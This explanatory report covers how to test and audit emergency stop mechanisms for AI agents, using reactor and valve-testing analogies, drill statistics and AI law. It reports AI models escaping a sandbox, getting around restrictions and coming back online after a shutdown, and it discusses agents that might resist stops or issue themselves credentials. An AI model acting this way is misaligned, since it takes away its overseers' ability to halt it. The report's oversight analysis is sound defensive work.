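Each part of the mechanism can lapse while the system works normally:

| Requirement | How it can lapse unnoticed | Evidence an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy halts | An engineer adds a new way to start agents, and the stop command does not cover it | Billing records for computing power, compared with the command's list of targets |
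| No queued work starts later | A new scheduling tool keeps its own queue | Jobs that started after earlier stops |
| Access rights end | Staff give agents a permanent password that the central system does not control | Login records after earlier stops |
| The stop is fast enough | The number of agents grows tenfold, but the command still halts them one at a time | Times from earlier drills, with the number of agents |
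| Somebody can order it | An authorised person leaves, or the credential that the command uses expires | Leaving dates and expiry dates |

Lapses can also overlap. Suppose two people can order a stop, and one leaves in March and isn't replaced. The mechanism still works until the other takes a week's holiday in August, when nobody can give the order. An auditor could later find that week in the company's staff records, but probably nobody would notice the gap at the time.

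In many reactors, the control rods drop when they lose power, so a power failure shuts the reactor down. This did not help at Salem, where the breakers that should have cut the power stuck. A stop command for an AI system usually depends on more things working, including a network connection and a valid credential. Developers can reduce this dependence by giving agents access rights that expire every hour unless a central system renews them. Staff could then halt renewals to cut off copies they did not know about. However, a fault in the renewal system would interrupt the service, and expiry does not affect credentials that agents have stolen from somebody else.

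### Partial-stroke testing

Operators of refineries and gas pipelines face a similar problem with emergency shutdown valves. These valves stay open for years and must close if something goes wrong, but fully closing one as a test can stop the plant. Many operators therefore use partial-stroke testing, which closes the valve part of the way, often 10 to 20 per cent of its travel, and then reopens it. Enough fluid still gets through to keep the plant running.

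The test can reveal a stuck stem or a failed actuator, the device that moves the valve. It does not show that the valve can travel the rest of the way, close fast enough or seal tightly. If the test measures only the stem's movement, a valve whose disc has come loose, like the one at Browns Ferry, would also pass.

Suppose that once every 40 years, on average, a valve develops a fault that would stop it from closing, and that the plant tests full closure every four years. By the λ*T*/2 formula, the valve's unavailability is about 5 per cent. Adding a monthly partial-stroke test that reveals 60 per cent of the faults reduces unavailability to about 2.1 per cent. Almost all of the remainder comes from faults that the partial test can't reveal, so running that test every day would still leave unavailability at about 2 per cent.

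A developer could test its stop command on 2 per cent of its agents, including some started in each possible way. This would check, with little disruption, whether someone has the authority to give the order, whether the command works and whether it reaches agents however they were started. But it would not show whether the command can handle every agent at once. If a developer has 10,000 agents and the command halts 100 a minute, the test would take two minutes, but stopping them all would take 100. Testers also cannot revoke a password for only 2 per cent of the agents if all of them share it.

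On a duplicate system, testers can halt every copy and revoke every password without interrupting anybody's work, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. They can also use scripted agents that try to restart themselves or issue themselves new passwords, which would be reckless on the real system. Agents doing ordinary work in a drill may not resist being stopped, so even a perfect record of drills is weak evidence that an agent that does resist could be stopped.

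However, the duplicate may differ from the real system in ways that hide a fault. An engineer who forgot to connect a new route to the stop command may also not have added that route to the duplicate. The duplicate probably also has fewer agents and different credentials. Duke's first oven test at Oconee had a similar weakness, because the breakers carried no current.

Only a full drill on the real system tests all its parts together. Testers need to start the drill by paging the person on duty without warning, because an announced drill will not show whether anybody answers at night. They also need to keep watching after the agents halt, for at least as long as the longest delay in any queue.

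### The cost of a full drill

A monthly drill that stops a service for ten minutes would interrupt it for two hours a year. If the operator promises 99.9 per cent availability, the service can be down for nearly nine hours a year, so the drills would use slightly less than a quarter of that allowance.

The interruption may do much more harm than the loss of those minutes. If 1,000 agents are on average halfway through 20-hour tasks and have not saved their progress, a stop loses 10,000 hours of work. Some customers may also depend on the service for something urgent. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduced on myctrl.tools, recommends standard protocols that limit disruption when an organisation deactivates an AI system, for example by using redundant or backup systems. This is sensible, but a backup that runs the same model with the same access could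 continue the behaviour that made the stop necessary.

Suppose a shutdown mechanism breaks once every two years on average and a full drill reveals every fault. The mechanism would be unavailable about 6 per cent of the time with quarterly drills and about 2 per cent with monthly drills. The eight extra drills would add 80 minutes of interruption a year. If the company needs a real emergency stop once every five years, the extra drills would prevent one failed stop in roughly 120 years and cause about 160 hours of interruption over that period. This looks worthwhile for agents that could break into other companies' systems, but not for one that sorts email.

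Developers can run some full drills with little extra disruption by using the emergency procedure, and timing it, when they retire a model or take a service down for maintenance. Reactor operators similarly save some tests for refuelling outages. Drills on internal agents are also a good way to start, since they inconvenience only the developer's own staff.

Practice may also make people more willing to order a stop. OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the hacking tests continue after the June alert, but someone who has never stopped a system and does not know how long it takes to restart has reason to hesitate. Making stops easier also creates a risk, because an attacker who gained the authority to order one could shut down the service. Requiring two people to approve every stop would reduce that risk, but it would slow the response and fail if one could not be reached.

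### What 12 successful drills prove

Suppose a company runs a full drill every month for a year and every one succeeds. If the chance of failure on each drill is *p*, and the drills are independent, the chance of 12 successes is (1 − *p*)¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

After 12 drills without a failure, the company can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure probabilities above about 22 per cent. A mechanism that fails one time in five would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all 12 drills.

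| Successful drills, with no failures | Failure probability excluded at 95% confidence | Time needed with monthly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% | 3 months |
| 12 | Above 22% | 1 year |
| 59 | Above 5% | About 5 years |
| 299 | Above 1% | About 25 years |

A single failure in the 12 drills would raise the limit from 22 to about 34 per cent. If the company then repairs the fault and argues that the failure no longer counts, by the same reasoning the successes before the repair do not count either, because they came from a different mechanism.

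The calculation also assumes that each drill tests the same system under the same conditions as a real emergency, but an AI developer may change its system many times a year. If a major change came after the tenth drill, only two drills tested the current version, and those two successes rule out only failure probabilities above 78 per cent. If every drill left out the same route, the 12 successes provide no evidence about stopping agents on that route.

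The mechanism may still be reliable. Even before running any drills, engineers may have good reasons to think so, such as a simple design and thorough tests of each part. But the drills alone can't support a claim of 99 per cent reliability, and a company that makes one should be able to point to other evidence.

### Other evidence an audit can use

Past emergency stops are often better tests than drills because nobody planned them and the system was carrying its normal load. For each one, an auditor should find out who gave the order, when the last copy of the system halted, and whether any job started or any password still worked afterwards. If staff had to send the order twice, that is a warning sign, even if the system eventually stopped.

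Response times can show that a mechanism is slowing down while it still passes every drill. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes, and the time needed rises steadily from 8 minutes in January to 26 in December. The mechanism has passed all 12 drills, but at that rate it will exceed the limit in about three months. The auditor can look for a cause, such as growth in the number of agents, before any drill fails.

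The auditor should also list everything that has changed since the last full drill, including new routes, credentials, suppliers and staff. This may be more useful than another year of identical drills. If a route opened on 1 March and the stop command never covered it, the exposure time still runs from 1 March, even if drills in April and May succeeded.

### What developers have disclosed about stopping their systems

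Developers have shown several times that they can pause their own systems. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI paused the long-running model that had found ways around its restrictions. TNW's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that many people in AI safety praised OpenAI for pausing a valued system and publishing the details.

In August OpenAI carried out a more selective stop. It announced on 7 August that Astra, a model it planned to release, might be its first with "critical" cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. According to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, OpenAI said it was pausing the internal deployments of Astra that did not meet its new security standards. A selective stop is less disruptive than a complete one, but the company needs an accurate list of deployments that shows which ones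 meet the standard, because a deployment missing from the list would keep running.

A stop also has to last. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about three days after the company shut down the package service they had taken over. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi quotes a reporter's notes from Washington in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "rogue model" had been deactivated permanently. An auditor would need to know whether the company kept the model's files and who can access them, because somebody with access could run the model again. Deleting the files would prevent this, but it would also prevent investigators from rerunning the model to study what it did.

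These cases are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up useful work for safety. They are weaker evidence that companies can stop a system in an emergency, because a company that pauses a project after deliberation can take hours to find every copy. The delay on 19 July is more relevant, but it includes the time staff took to understand the alert and decide what to do, as well as any delay in the stopping mechanism.

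### Outside grades for containment

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by two former OpenAI employees, graded five companies on six practices, including containment, monitoring and outside review. La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* reports the overall grades as C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, D+ for Google, D− for xAI and F for Meta. Guidelight gave Google credit for its latest safety plans but marked it down for not yet putting them into practice. It found few concrete plans at xAI or Meta.

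Guidelight concluded that the companies had too few preventive measures, so a misbehaving AI could disable their systems. This is a particular problem for a shutdown mechanism that runs on machines AI agents can control. Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's founders, told La Nación that a more active defence is needed but costs more and creates more friction. He also wants such practices built into development so that they do not depend on who leads the company.

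Guidelight based the grades on dozens of reports about the companies' safety practices, not on drills. A company could therefore score badly if it keeps an excellent stop procedure secret, or score well if it publishes a good plan but never tests it. Secrecy may sometimes be justified, since a detailed plan could help an attacker or a model defeat the stop mechanism. But a company can publish how often it runs drills and how long they take without revealing how the mechanism works.

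The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Meta fourth and xAI seventh, with a failing grade for xAI, whereas Guidelight placed xAI above Meta. Both results can be right because the index covers a wider range of subjects, including governance and technical research. Neither the index nor Guidelight's overall grade shows whether a particular company could halt its agents within 30 minutes.

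Companies also publish their plans in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers against 65 criteria from risk management standards in AI and other high-risk industries, and notes that legislation draws on these frameworks. If a company promised regular drills in its framework, auditors could check whether it had held them.

### Whether the law requires a working stop button

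Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop can cause harm, for example if the system is controlling a machine or is halfway through changing a set of records.

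The European Commission's proposed postponement of the high-risk rules also covers Article 14. It would move the latest start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require periodic tests of the stop function. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale. These duties might lead a careful company to run regular drills, but none of them sets an interval. A stop button could therefore pass its test before sale and break a month later, and no one would be required to test it again. An American reactor's licence,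 by contrast, specifies how often the plant must test its safety equipment.

Article 14, like the Act's logging rules, would not normally cover a developer's internal agents. Even for systems it covers, it does not specify what should happen to other running copies, queued work or access rights.

In July 2026, Reuters (2026) reported on a proposed AI Kill Switch Act that would let U.S. federal authorities halt AI models. A separate bill from six members of the House of Representatives would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. An order to stop a model would be of little use if the developer could not carry it out, so the audits might be more useful if they included an unannounced shutdown drill.

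For now, the United States relies largely on the companies' promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan in September 2026 that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". An auditor could reasonably begin by asking each company for the date of its last full drill, the time the last copy halted, and a list of what has changed since.
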